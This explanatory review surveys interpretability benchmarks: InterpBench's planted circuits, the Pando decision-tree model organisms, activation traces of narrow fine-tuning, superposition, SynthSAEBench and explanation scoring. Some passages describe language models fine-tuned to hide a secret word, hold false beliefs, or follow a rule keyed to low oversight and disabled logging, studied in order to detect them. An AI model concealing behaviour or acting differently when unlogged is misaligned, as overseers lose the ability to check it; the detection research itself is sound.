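In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train a transformer to carry out a known algorithm instead of writing its weights. They start with an untrained transformer and a program compiled by Tracr, and decide in advance which component of the transformer should do which step of the program.

The training relies on *interchange interventions*, in which researchers run a network on one input but replace one component's activation with its activation on another input. For example, when the program that counts "x" tokens runs on the input "c a", both marks are 0, so it outputs 0, 0. If researchers swap in the marks from the input "x a", which are 1 and 0, the program outputs 1, 1/2. A transformer that uses the chosen component to represent the marks should also output 1, 1/2 after the same swap. Researchers train the transformer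 to match the program's output after such swaps.

The swaps never touch the components that are supposed to play no part, and Gupta and colleagues found that these components often affected the output anyway. Their stricter version of the training also swaps these components' activations and penalises any change in the output. A third part of the training rewards correct answers when nothing is swapped.

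The benchmark contains 86 small transformers, 85 of which implement Tracr programs. The other implements a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2, which works out who receives something in a sentence. The 16 main models were trained until they passed every swap test on validation data, for both the circuit and the spare components.

#### How realistic the trained circuits are

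Gupta and colleagues offer two main pieces of evidence that these networks resemble ordinary ones. For the "x"-counting task, they compared the weights of one MLP in three networks: the compiled one, their own and one trained normally on the same task. Their network's weights had almost the same distribution as the normally trained network's, while the compiled network's distribution was very different.

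InterpBench also tests ACDC, which searches for circuits by removing connections and checking the effect, on the same three kinds of network. The test disables the components that ACDC rejected and measures how accurate the network remains at different ACDC settings. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the results for InterpBench's networks were closer to those for normally trained networks than the compiled networks' results were. This is better evidence than the weights because it shows how an interpretability method behaves. But the normally trained networks were also tiny and did only one task each, so the test doesn't show that InterpBench's networks resemble a language model.

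The training may also affect how InterpBench ranks methods. ACDC did much better than Subnetwork Probing, which relies on gradients (how much the output would change if a number inside the network changed slightly). Earlier tests on circuits found by people had not shown a clear difference between the two. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to a perfect score. Subnetwork Probing may therefore do worse on InterpBench than it would on a normally trained network. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients also relies on gradients but did about as well as ACDC, so small gradients don't harm every such method.

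InterpBench's networks have too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues didn't use them to test sparse autoencoders. Other researchers test those on synthetic activation data. InterpBench is still useful, partly because there are few alternatives. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which uses the benchmark to study circuit-finding methods, there is no established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

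#### From planted circuits to a circuit in Llama

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of InterpBench's circuits to test explainers rather than circuit-finding methods. They described the role of each of the 163 components, based on the original programs. The agent HyVE received each circuit, proposed what every component does, and tested its proposals by intervening on the network. It also had to describe the overall task.

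They then ran HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. The researchers used their own interventions to work out reference roles for the circuit's ten components. The table shows the results with three language models running the agent.

| Model running HyVE | Planted circuits: quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Planted circuits: tasks described correctly | Llama circuit: components described correctly |
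|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |

Gemini ranked first on the planted circuits and last on the real one, which came from Llama. A likely reason is that the Llama circuit included components that seem important but have little effect on the answer, and Gemini often mistook them for real causes. InterpBench's training removes such distractions. The difference in judges is probably not the main reason. People scored the Llama circuit, while two language models, one of them Gemini, scored the planted circuits, but each answer received the lower of the two models' scores, and these mostly agreed with human ratings. One real circuit is not enough to judge the benchmark by, but it shows a difficulty that the planted circuits lack.

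### Pando: rules taught to a language model

In the third approach, researchers *fine-tune* a language model that can already hold a conversation, training it further on examples of a chosen behaviour. They call the result a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) taught yes-or-no rules to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Each input describes a case using ten labelled fields, which for a car include brand, colour, price and horsepower. The rule is a random decision tree with a depth of one to four, where depth is the number of fields the tree uses. For example, one tree of depth 3 gives "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70, and it assigns a yes or no to every other combination of those three fields.

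Each model trained on 100,000 examples in about a thousand wordings, and the researchers kept a model only if it followed its rule more than 95% of the time. They made 20 models for every combination of four depths, three scenarios (buying a car, choosing a film and judging whether a request breaks a policy) and three kinds of explanation, 720 in all. Some models learned to give the true reason for each answer, some to give a false reason based on other fields, and some to answer without giving a reason.

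The false reasons are meant to avoid a problem with many earlier tests. If a model states its rule when asked, an interpretability tool can seem to work even though asking the model would have worked just as well.

To test a tool, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 ten inputs with the studied model's answers and the tool's output for each. GPT-5.1 wrote a guess at the model's rule, and GPT-4.1 used that guess to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. *Held-out accuracy* is the share of those 90 predictions that matched the model's answers. A second score, *field F1*, is high only if the written rule names most of the right fields and few wrong ones.

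| Information besides the ten answers | Accuracy: no reasons | Accuracy: true reasons | Accuracy: false reasons | Field F1: no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
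| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

Asking the models worked best when they gave true reasons. Otherwise, only plain gradients and RelP, a refined version of them, helped. Both measure how strongly each field influences the answer. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations directly into words, made almost no difference.

Even RelP's gain of 3.7 to 6.4 points is modest. A simple program with no access to the network's insides did nearly as well. It generated random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten answers and combined their votes, which gave 77.1% accuracy without reasons and 78.5% with false ones. The program relied on the rule being a decision tree, which nobody would know about a natural behaviour. Knowing the form of a planted answer can therefore help almost as much as looking inside the network.

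RelP's advantage is clearer in the choice of fields. At depth 4, it raised field F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. A tree of this depth has 15 decision points, and ten examples are too few to work out all their thresholds, even for someone who knows the fields.

To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues also compared the scores each tool gave to the five car fields that have only two possible values. Whether a field was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens's scores was explained by which field was being scored. Its scores mostly reflected that the text was about, say, colour, whether or not colour affected the decision.

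Like FIND, this work treats failure in a simple setting as a reason to doubt a tool. But fine-tuning doesn't always make a planted rule easier to find than a natural one.

### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Companies train their models on text from the internet and then on a broad mixture of tasks, but a model organism usually gets its behaviour from examples on a single theme. Cloud and Slocum (2025) point out in *Narrow finetuning is different* that this narrow training leaves most of the model's other behaviour unconstrained, which can then change in unusual ways.

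In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's activations reveal the planted behaviour. They studied 33 fine-tuned models, including some that have false beliefs about baking, give bad medical advice or hide a secret word. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the first five tokens, and averaged the differences.

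They then translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the model's activations while it generated text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The words for its difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cats. Across the kinds of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

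An agent based on GPT-5 used these clues to guess what each model had learned. With the clues and up to five questions to the model, it got at least the general idea for 91% of the models and many of the details for 30%. Without the clues, but with up to 50 questions, those figures were 39% and 1%.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by favouring words about baking, whatever the input. To check this, they removed the part of the activations that carried the trace in three models. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, as expected, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third became slightly worse on ordinary text, by about as much as when they removed unrelated parts.

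Ordinary chat training left little or no such trace. A behaviour learned during broad training is one of thousands and is unlikely to affect the model's activations on unrelated text so strongly. Planted behaviours can therefore be much easier to find than natural ones, and a tool can score well by detecting the recent narrow training rather than the behaviour itself. Researchers examining a natural behaviour also rarely have a copy of the model that lacks only that behaviour.

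#### Mixing in ordinary text

Minder and colleagues tried to weaken these traces by adding ordinary web text to the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary text for every ten on the theme made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts, none of the agents averaged above the grade for identifying the general topic. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the behaviour.

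Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that this remedy is unreliable. They trained 61 models, each with one of three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify each model's habit with several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the oracle clearly less accurate in two, clearly more accurate in two, and made little difference in the other four.

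Matching the strength of the habit may explain part of the disagreement, since weaker learning could account for some of the fading that Minder and colleagues saw. The training method strongly affected how easily habits could be read, even when the models behaved alike. Habits that the researchers added during one stage of the model's original training were usually among the hardest to read. Habits were also hard to read in "student" models that learned them from another model's answers. Oracles identified these habits 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly.

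Behaviours planted during a model's original training are arguably more realistic than those it learns from the answers of another model with the planted behaviour, because the model learns them along with everything else. The second method takes fewer resources and makes the test harder, but a behaviour that is hard to identify isn't necessarily realistic, and there is no particular reason to think that natural behaviours arise this way. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways.

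#### Damage that hides a behaviour

Narrow fine-tuning can also make a planted behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of Pando's models and found that their scores on open-ended chat questions had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Their written reasoning on maths problems had also become easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining the models on the same rules, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, largely repaired this damage.

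The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat ability recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens may have done poorly in Pando partly because the models were damaged. If so, its failure there is weaker evidence against it than it appears, because it might work better on undamaged models.

The effect doesn't always go in this direction. Wang and colleagues also planted biases in a model that answers medical questions. A related tool revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat ability.

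They also advise against routinely adding chat data, because it made the models' reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. The models copied the style of the added text, for example by using many more bullet lists. They suggest averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones instead. In one model with an age bias, an average with 20% original weights left the bias about as strong and moved the model's other abilities back towards normal.

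### Whether the network uses only what researchers planted

All of these methods involve a trade-off between realistic training and certainty about the algorithm. Researchers who train a network in a realistic way can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they had in mind, which was a problem for Tracr's sorting program after only mild compression. If they force the network to learn a particular algorithm, it is unclear whether real networks ever learn such algorithms. The forced training may also have left the network in an unnatural state, a concern raised by the tiny gradients in InterpBench.

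A network can contain a planted mechanism without using it, or use other mechanisms as well. The three methods give different degrees of certainty that the network uses only the planted one.

| Method | What researchers know | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr, without compression | Every step of the computation | Whether trained networks work in a similar way |
| InterpBench | Which components carry out which steps on the tested kind of input | How each component does its step, and what happens on other inputs |
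| Pando | Which rule the answers follow, with few exceptions | How the network computes the rule |

The swap tests are good evidence that InterpBench's spare components don't affect the answer, but they would miss a component that adds the same fixed amount every time, because swapping its activation for another would change nothing. When Gupta and colleagues set the spare components to zero instead, some had an effect. This could mean that the planted circuits aren't quite the whole mechanism, or it could be a fault of the test. Setting a component to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs normally, and many researchers consider this test unreliable.

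For Pando, Zhong and colleagues changed each field's value 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and found that the model's answers depended on the fields in the planted rule. This doesn't show how the model arrives at its answers, and the researchers don't claim that it stores a decision tree. Pando's answer key can therefore be used to check whether a tool finds the right fields, but not whether it describes the right computation. The scores also don't cover the model's exceptions to the rule, because the test inputs included only cases that it decided according to the rule.

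Some networks may have no single right computation to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different circuits can reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that several algorithms can pass the same kind of swap test on one network. So a tool that reports a mechanism other than the planted one might have found an equally good description. Before marking the tool's answer wrong, researchers can intervene on the network to see which mechanism better predicts the result.

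Planted mechanisms are still useful because they let researchers catch a method being wrong. With real networks, a plausible explanation can survive for years because nothing contradicts it. But researchers can't simply try to raise scores on InterpBench, as developers do with MMLU, because a method may improve by exploiting the way the mechanism was planted. A higher score is more convincing if the method also improves on networks made in a different way, and if researchers can show what it is detecting.

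## How real components differ: polysemanticity and superposition

Most of the artificial neurons and planted circuits described so far have a separate place for each feature. Trained networks probably store many more features than they have dimensions, and simple geometry shows how this changes what a neuron responds to.

### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer represents each feature as a direction. Its activations on an input are then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. A two-dimensional layer has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent five features, A to E, if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighboring directions 72 degrees apart.

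A neuron in the next layer can detect A by measuring how far the activations reach in A's direction. For a single feature of strength 1, this is the cosine of the angle between that feature's direction and A's:

- A itself: cos 0° = 1
- B and E, the neighbours of A: cos 72° = 0.31
- C and D, on the far side: cos 144° = −0.81

If the neuron is *rectified*, it outputs 0 instead of a negative number, so it gives 1 for A, 0.31 for B or E, and 0 for C or D.

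The neuron adds the contributions of all the features present before rectification. B and E together therefore give an output of 0.62 when A is absent. If A, C and D are all present, the sum is 1 − 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.62, so the neuron outputs 0 despite the presence of A.

Redesigning the neuron wouldn't reliably prevent its false response to B and E together. Their directions add up to exactly the same activations as A alone at a strength of 0.62, so if A's strength can vary, the next layer can't distinguish the two cases. Subtracting 0.31 from the neuron's input would remove its false responses to B alone and E alone, but would also reduce its response to A to 0.69 and still leave a response of 0.31 to B and E together.

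In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover the features. When the features were present on nearly every input, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

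Superposition is worthwhile when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, then B and E occur together without A on 0.9% of inputs. If each is present on 1%, they do so on only about 0.01%.

Larger layers have another advantage, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The two features in each pair then interfere only slightly with each other, though there are far more pairs. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of their results apply to real networks.

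### Why an OR neuron is a poor model of superposition

MAIA's artificial "A OR B" neurons also respond to more than one concept, but they detect each concept separately and average the two confidences if both are present. Confidences of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B therefore give an activation of 0.7, less than for A alone. In the pentagon, however, adding B to A raises the activation.

The table compares the two neurons when every feature present has a strength of 1 and the detector is fully confident.

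| Features present | Pentagon neuron aligned with A | Artificial "A OR B" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.31 | 1 |
| E | 0.31 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1 |
| B and E | 0.62 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 1 |
| A, C and D | 0 | 1 |

Either A or B is enough for a full response from the OR neuron. In the pentagon neuron, B adds to the response to A and C reduces it, so neither description is correct for both neurons.

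The best description also differs if the features never occur together. The next table shows how closely four descriptions would predict each neuron's activations, as correlations calculated for five equally rare features that almost never occur together.

| Description | Pentagon neuron | "A OR B" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A OR B" | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| "A OR B OR E" | 0.86 | 0.82 |
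| "A, and a third as much for B or E" | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Naming only A describes the pentagon neuron better than listing A, B and E, the three features that activate it, because the list treats all three as equal. An explainer that does well on OR neurons by listing every concept it finds could therefore do worse on neurons in superposition. MAIA's prompt encourages such lists, and a benchmark of OR neurons can't reveal this problem.

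### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Shi and colleagues show how neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In their example, two features each start with their own neuron. Rotating both feature directions together by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other and the next layer can recover both perfectly.

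Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features. In these networks, random starting weights can favour the same neuron for several features, and noise or a training penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep those features on that neuron. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) notes that polysemantic neurons can be stable without being necessary for good performance. It cites evidence that many of them belong to several overlapping circuits, and that separating the circuits gives units with clearer meanings.

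According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained network. This matters for judging MAIA's benchmark because, apart from the averaging, an OR neuron may be a reasonable stand-in for a neuron that acquired two unrelated features by accident and responds fully to both. If most polysemantic neurons come from superposition, an OR neuron is a much worse stand-in for them.

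### What else the artificial neurons lack

MAIA's artificial neurons also have almost no weak responses, because the program discards detections below a confidence threshold. In real networks, much of a neuron's effect comes from inputs that activate it only moderately. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) set each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each picture.

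| Pictures with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 pictures) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 pictures) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 15 pictures matters almost nine times as much as an average picture, so it makes sense for explainers to start with them. But MILAN, one of the methods MAIA was compared with, uses only these pictures. The measure may somewhat overstate the importance of the other pictures, because it adds up changes in both directions and so includes small, haphazard changes on thousands of pictures.

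A neuron's weaker responses can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it mainly responds to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. They tested the descriptions by replacing the neuron's activations with predicted ones and measuring how well the network still worked. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods. Part of this lead could come from shared errors, because one version of SigLIP helped choose the concepts and another predicted the activations. Still, a single concept was clearly not enough to describe many neurons.

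Some neurons respond to patterns that are hard to put into words. The early layers of image networks mostly detect edges and other simple patterns, which MAIA's artificial neurons can't imitate. Rott Shaham and colleagues had experts describe real neurons in the classifier ResNet-152, then generated pictures that should or shouldn't activate them. In the last group of layers, the average activation was 7.89 for pictures that fitted the description and 1.99 for the others. In an early group, it was 0.46 and 0.64, so the descriptions didn't predict which pictures would activate the neurons more. The early result comes from only about four neurons, but it suggests that a benchmark without such neurons omits some of the hardest cases.

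Colin and colleagues found that people could sometimes predict where in a picture a feature would be active without being able to say what it represented. Features active in a small area were generally easier to interpret than those spread across the picture. MAIA's artificial neurons have an advantage on both counts, because each has a name and a precise outline around the matching object.

A network may also encode a concept that no single neuron represents. OpenAI researchers found that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but they couldn't find a "San Francisco" neuron or break the concept down into units for simpler ideas such as "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP stored the concept as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form. An explainer that studies one neuron at a time would miss such a concept, even if it described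 each neuron well.

The apparent meaning of a neuron also depends on the inputs researchers use. If the pictures contain B and E but never A, the pentagon neuron will respond most strongly to pictures with both B and E, and an explainer will probably describe that combination. Bau and colleagues found a similar problem in a real network, where a unit seemed to respond to sofas in 20 pictures but to ceilings in a larger sample. Even a clear pattern among the strongest examples is weak evidence. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top examples for random directions formed a coherent pattern about as often as those for trained neurons.

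Finally, an artificial neuron has no effect on anything, because no network uses its output. A real neuron's effect can differ from what its activations suggest. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that are active on text about lying, but they caution that a model can represent lying without lying itself. They therefore tested separately whether a feature's concept was present when the feature was active and whether changing the feature affected the model's behaviour.

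Researchers can also test whether a description of a real neuron is useful. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a network to recognise dog breeds from pictures that usually showed each breed against a particular background. MAIA examined 50 neurons and chose 22 that seemed to respond to the breed regardless of the background. When the backgrounds changed, a classifier based on those 22 neurons was 83.7% accurate, compared with 77.9% for one based on all 50. Descriptions of MAIA's artificial neurons can't be tested in this way.

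### SynthSAEBench: 16,384 features in 768 dimensions

Some benchmarks do include superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, skip the network altogether and generate artificial activations from known features. They use these to test sparse autoencoders, whose purpose is to recover features from activations. Earlier tests of this kind often had fewer than ten independent features. SynthSAEBench has 16,384, and generates each set of activations as follows:

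1. The program starts with a fixed list of 16,384 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. It chose them at random and then adjusted them to reduce their overlap. On average, the cosine between a feature and the one it overlaps with most is about 0.15, ignoring the sign.
2. It draws the features that are present. The most common has a 40% chance and the rarest a 0.05% chance, and some features tend to occur together.
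3. It draws a strength for each of these features, typically between 4 and 5.
4. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 family trees. A feature can be present only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and two features with the same parent can't both be present. A stronger parent also makes its child stronger.
5. It multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds a constant offset. On average, about 34 features are present.

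The animal names only illustrate the structure, since the artificial features have no meanings. The benchmark can therefore test whether a method finds the right directions, but not whether an explainer describes them correctly.

#### Scoring the recovered features

The SAE receives only the finished activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving it a dictionary of 4,096 directions, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer directions than the model has features. They score the result in three main ways.

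*Variance explained* measures how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations. The *mean correlation coefficient* measures how closely its learned directions match the true ones. It is the average absolute cosine between paired directions, where each learned direction is paired with a different true one to give the best overall match. An SAE whose learned directions each matched a different true one exactly would score 1.

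The third score, F1, measures whether each dictionary entry is active at the right times. Suppose a feature is present in 100 samples, and the matching entry is active in 120, including 90 of those 100. Then 75% of the entry's activations are correct, and the entry detects 90% of the feature's occurrences, which gives an F1 of 0.82. The benchmark averages this score over all entries.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the true features. With real language models, researchers can measure reconstruction directly, but they don't have the list of true features that the other two scores require.

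#### Behaviours it shares with language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE and found several patterns that other researchers had already reported for language models:

- *Matryoshka* SAEs, which train the first part of the dictionary to work without the rest, recovered the features best but rebuilt the activations poorly.
- *Matching Pursuit* SAEs rebuilt the activations best but recovered the features poorly.
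- Two leading designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, performed about equally well.
- Allowing more dictionary entries to be active at once detected more occurrences of the features but also caused more false alarms.
- Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers detected features better than any SAE, with an average F1 of 0.97 compared with at most about 0.88.

This is some evidence that the artificial data resembles real activations in ways that matter to SAEs. The researchers already knew what to expect when they designed the benchmark, so the evidence would be stronger if they had predicted a pattern before anyone saw it in a language model. But when the researchers varied the correlations, frequencies and hierarchy, Matryoshka SAEs generally remained best at recovering features and Matching Pursuit SAEs best at rebuilding activations, so these two results don't seem to depend on one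 particular choice of settings.

#### How Matching Pursuit exploits superposition

Most SAEs select all the active dictionary entries in a single step, but a Matching Pursuit SAE selects them one at a time. It finds the entry that best matches the activations, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats this on what is left.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the amount of superposition by changing the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and every SAE except the Matching Pursuit SAE rebuilt the activations less accurately. The Matching Pursuit SAE rebuilt them more accurately, but its scores for recovering the features fell. The researchers conclude that it was using accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstruction.

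The pentagon shows how this is possible. When B and E are present with strength 1, the activations equal 0.62 times A's direction. Matching Pursuit compares the activations with each direction and gets 0.62 for A and 0.19 for both B and E. It therefore picks A and subtracts A's contribution, which leaves zero. The reconstruction is perfect, but it uses only A, which was absent, instead of B and E.

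Other SAEs can also mistake B and E for A. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that Matching Pursuit is more prone to such errors because choosing step by step gives it more freedom to fit the activations. If they are right, a new type of SAE that rebuilds a language model's activations unusually well may be worse at finding the model's features.

#### Whether it is easier than a real network

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails on SynthSAEBench is unlikely to work on a real language model, because the artificial data has exactly the structure that SAEs are designed to find. This argument, like the one about FIND, holds only if the artificial case is easier in every way that matters.

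An SAE might struggle with superposition in the benchmark but cope with it in a larger model, where features may overlap less. The researchers estimate that the benchmark's average overlap of 0.15 is similar to what a billion random features would produce in Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2,000 dimensions. In a model with 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion random features would overlap less. But features in real networks aren't random, and related ones may overlap much more than this estimate implies.

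The small dictionary also makes it impossible to recover all the features perfectly, since 16,384 features can't each have their own entry when there are only 4,096. This makes SAEs more likely to combine several features in one entry. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think this is a realistic difficulty that better SAEs should overcome, but it means a low score has more than one cause.

### Whether real features are fixed directions

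SynthSAEBench's main assumption is that activations are sums of fixed directions, one for each feature. The idea that real networks work this way is called the *linear representation hypothesis*.

Elhage and colleagues give several reasons to expect features to be directions. A neural network's computation is mostly multiplying and adding, so a neuron can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction. Also, in a well-known result about the lists of numbers that language systems use to represent words, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives approximately the numbers for "queen", as one would expect if gender and royalty were directions.

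Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Changing the strength of such features altered the model's behaviour in ways that fitted their apparent meanings. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, with fewer than 300 features active per token on average.

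These results show that many useful directions exist, but not that they account for everything. An SAE can only build activations from directions, so it would represent any other structure as directions too. Up to 35% of the variation remained unexplained, which could be due to missing features, imperfect training or information that isn't stored as directions. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely changed from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

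Shi and colleagues also report direct counterexamples, in which language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions at once. For example, a network might store the time of day as a position on a circle, so that 11 p.m. is close to midnight. No single direction could represent this, because moving along a straight line never leads back to the start. An SAE might use separate entries for morning, afternoon and night, each of which would look like a sensible feature, without representing the circle that connects them.

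So the evidence supports a weak version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent many features as directions, better than a strong version that covers all of them. In SynthSAEBench's data, every feature is a direction, as in the strong version. Since SAEs make mistakes even on this data, their failures on language models aren't necessarily evidence against the hypothesis. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem is the SAEs rather than the hypothesis. Their experiments can't show this, because both could contribute to the failures on a real model.

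Choosing feature directions at random is a further simplification. In SynthSAEBench, "dog" and "golden retriever" are no closer together than any other two features, even though "golden retriever" requires "dog". In small trained networks, according to Shi and colleagues, features that often occur together can form clusters or rings, which resemble structures that researchers have found in language models. Researchers also don't know how many features a benchmark should have, or how correlated and hierarchical those features should be.

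Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest generating data under other assumptions, such as features that lie on curved surfaces, and comparing how SAEs train on it with how they train on language models. A close match would be indirect evidence for those assumptions, though several structures might match equally well.

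## Scoring explanations of real components with language models

Real components have no known correct description, so researchers usually score a description by how well a judge can use it to predict the component's activity.

### Four ways to test a description

OpenAI scored its descriptions of GPT-2's neurons by *simulation*, which works as follows:

1. Researchers run texts through the network and record the component's activation on every token.
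2. The judge gets the description and the texts, but not the activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, taken over all the tokens together.

Suppose a feature's activations on five tokens are 0, 6, 0, 2 and 0, and a judge given the description "the colour black" predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.94. Halving every prediction wouldn't change it, so the judge has to predict the pattern of activations but not their scale.

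Simulation is expensive because the judge has to produce a number for every token. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, cites estimates of $3,600 for simulating 100,000 features with a large Llama model and $588 for *detection*. In detection, the judge reads short excerpts, some of which activate the feature, and decides whether the description fits anything in each excerpt.

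In *fuzzing*, a program also marks some of the tokens, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens are instances of the description. The marked tokens activated the feature in the activating excerpts but not in the other excerpts. The usual score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of activating excerpts that the judge accepts and the share of other excerpts that it rejects. A judge that guesses or always says yes gets 0.5.

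For vision models, researchers can measure a neuron's response to generated pictures of the described concept, as Rott Shaham and colleagues did with MAIA's descriptions. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) calculate two scores from these responses. The first is the neuron's average activation on the generated pictures divided by its highest activation on a collection of real ones. The second, AUC, is how often a generated picture activates the neuron more than a random picture does.

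| Test | What a model supplies | What the network supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A predicted activation for each token | The real activation for each token |
| Detection | A verdict on whether the description fits an excerpt | Whether the excerpt activates the component |
| Fuzzing | A verdict on whether the description fits the marked tokens | Which excerpts activate the component, and on which tokens |
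| Generated images | The test pictures | The neuron's response to each picture |

In the three text tests, the correct answers come from the network, but each test also needs enough texts. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) had the same language model write each label and check it on five activating and five non-activating texts. They trusted labels with an F1 above 0.9, which requires the model to accept all five activating texts and at most one non-activating text. A label that fits 90% of the feature's activating texts and 20% of other texts would pass about 44% of the time.

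### A rule that only counts marks

Chen investigated whether a fuzzing score can be high for reasons unrelated to the description. The main data were verdicts from past fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website with SAE features and automatic descriptions of them. Each run has about 20 activating excerpts and five others. Over 1,001 runs on 500 random features of GPT-2 small, the judges, almost always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838.

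The program that prepares the excerpts gives away the answers by the way it places the marks:

1. In an activating excerpt, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest activation in that excerpt.
2. It then counts all the active tokens in the activating excerpts, including the weakly active ones, and rounds the average up.
3. It marks that number of tokens in every non-activating excerpt.

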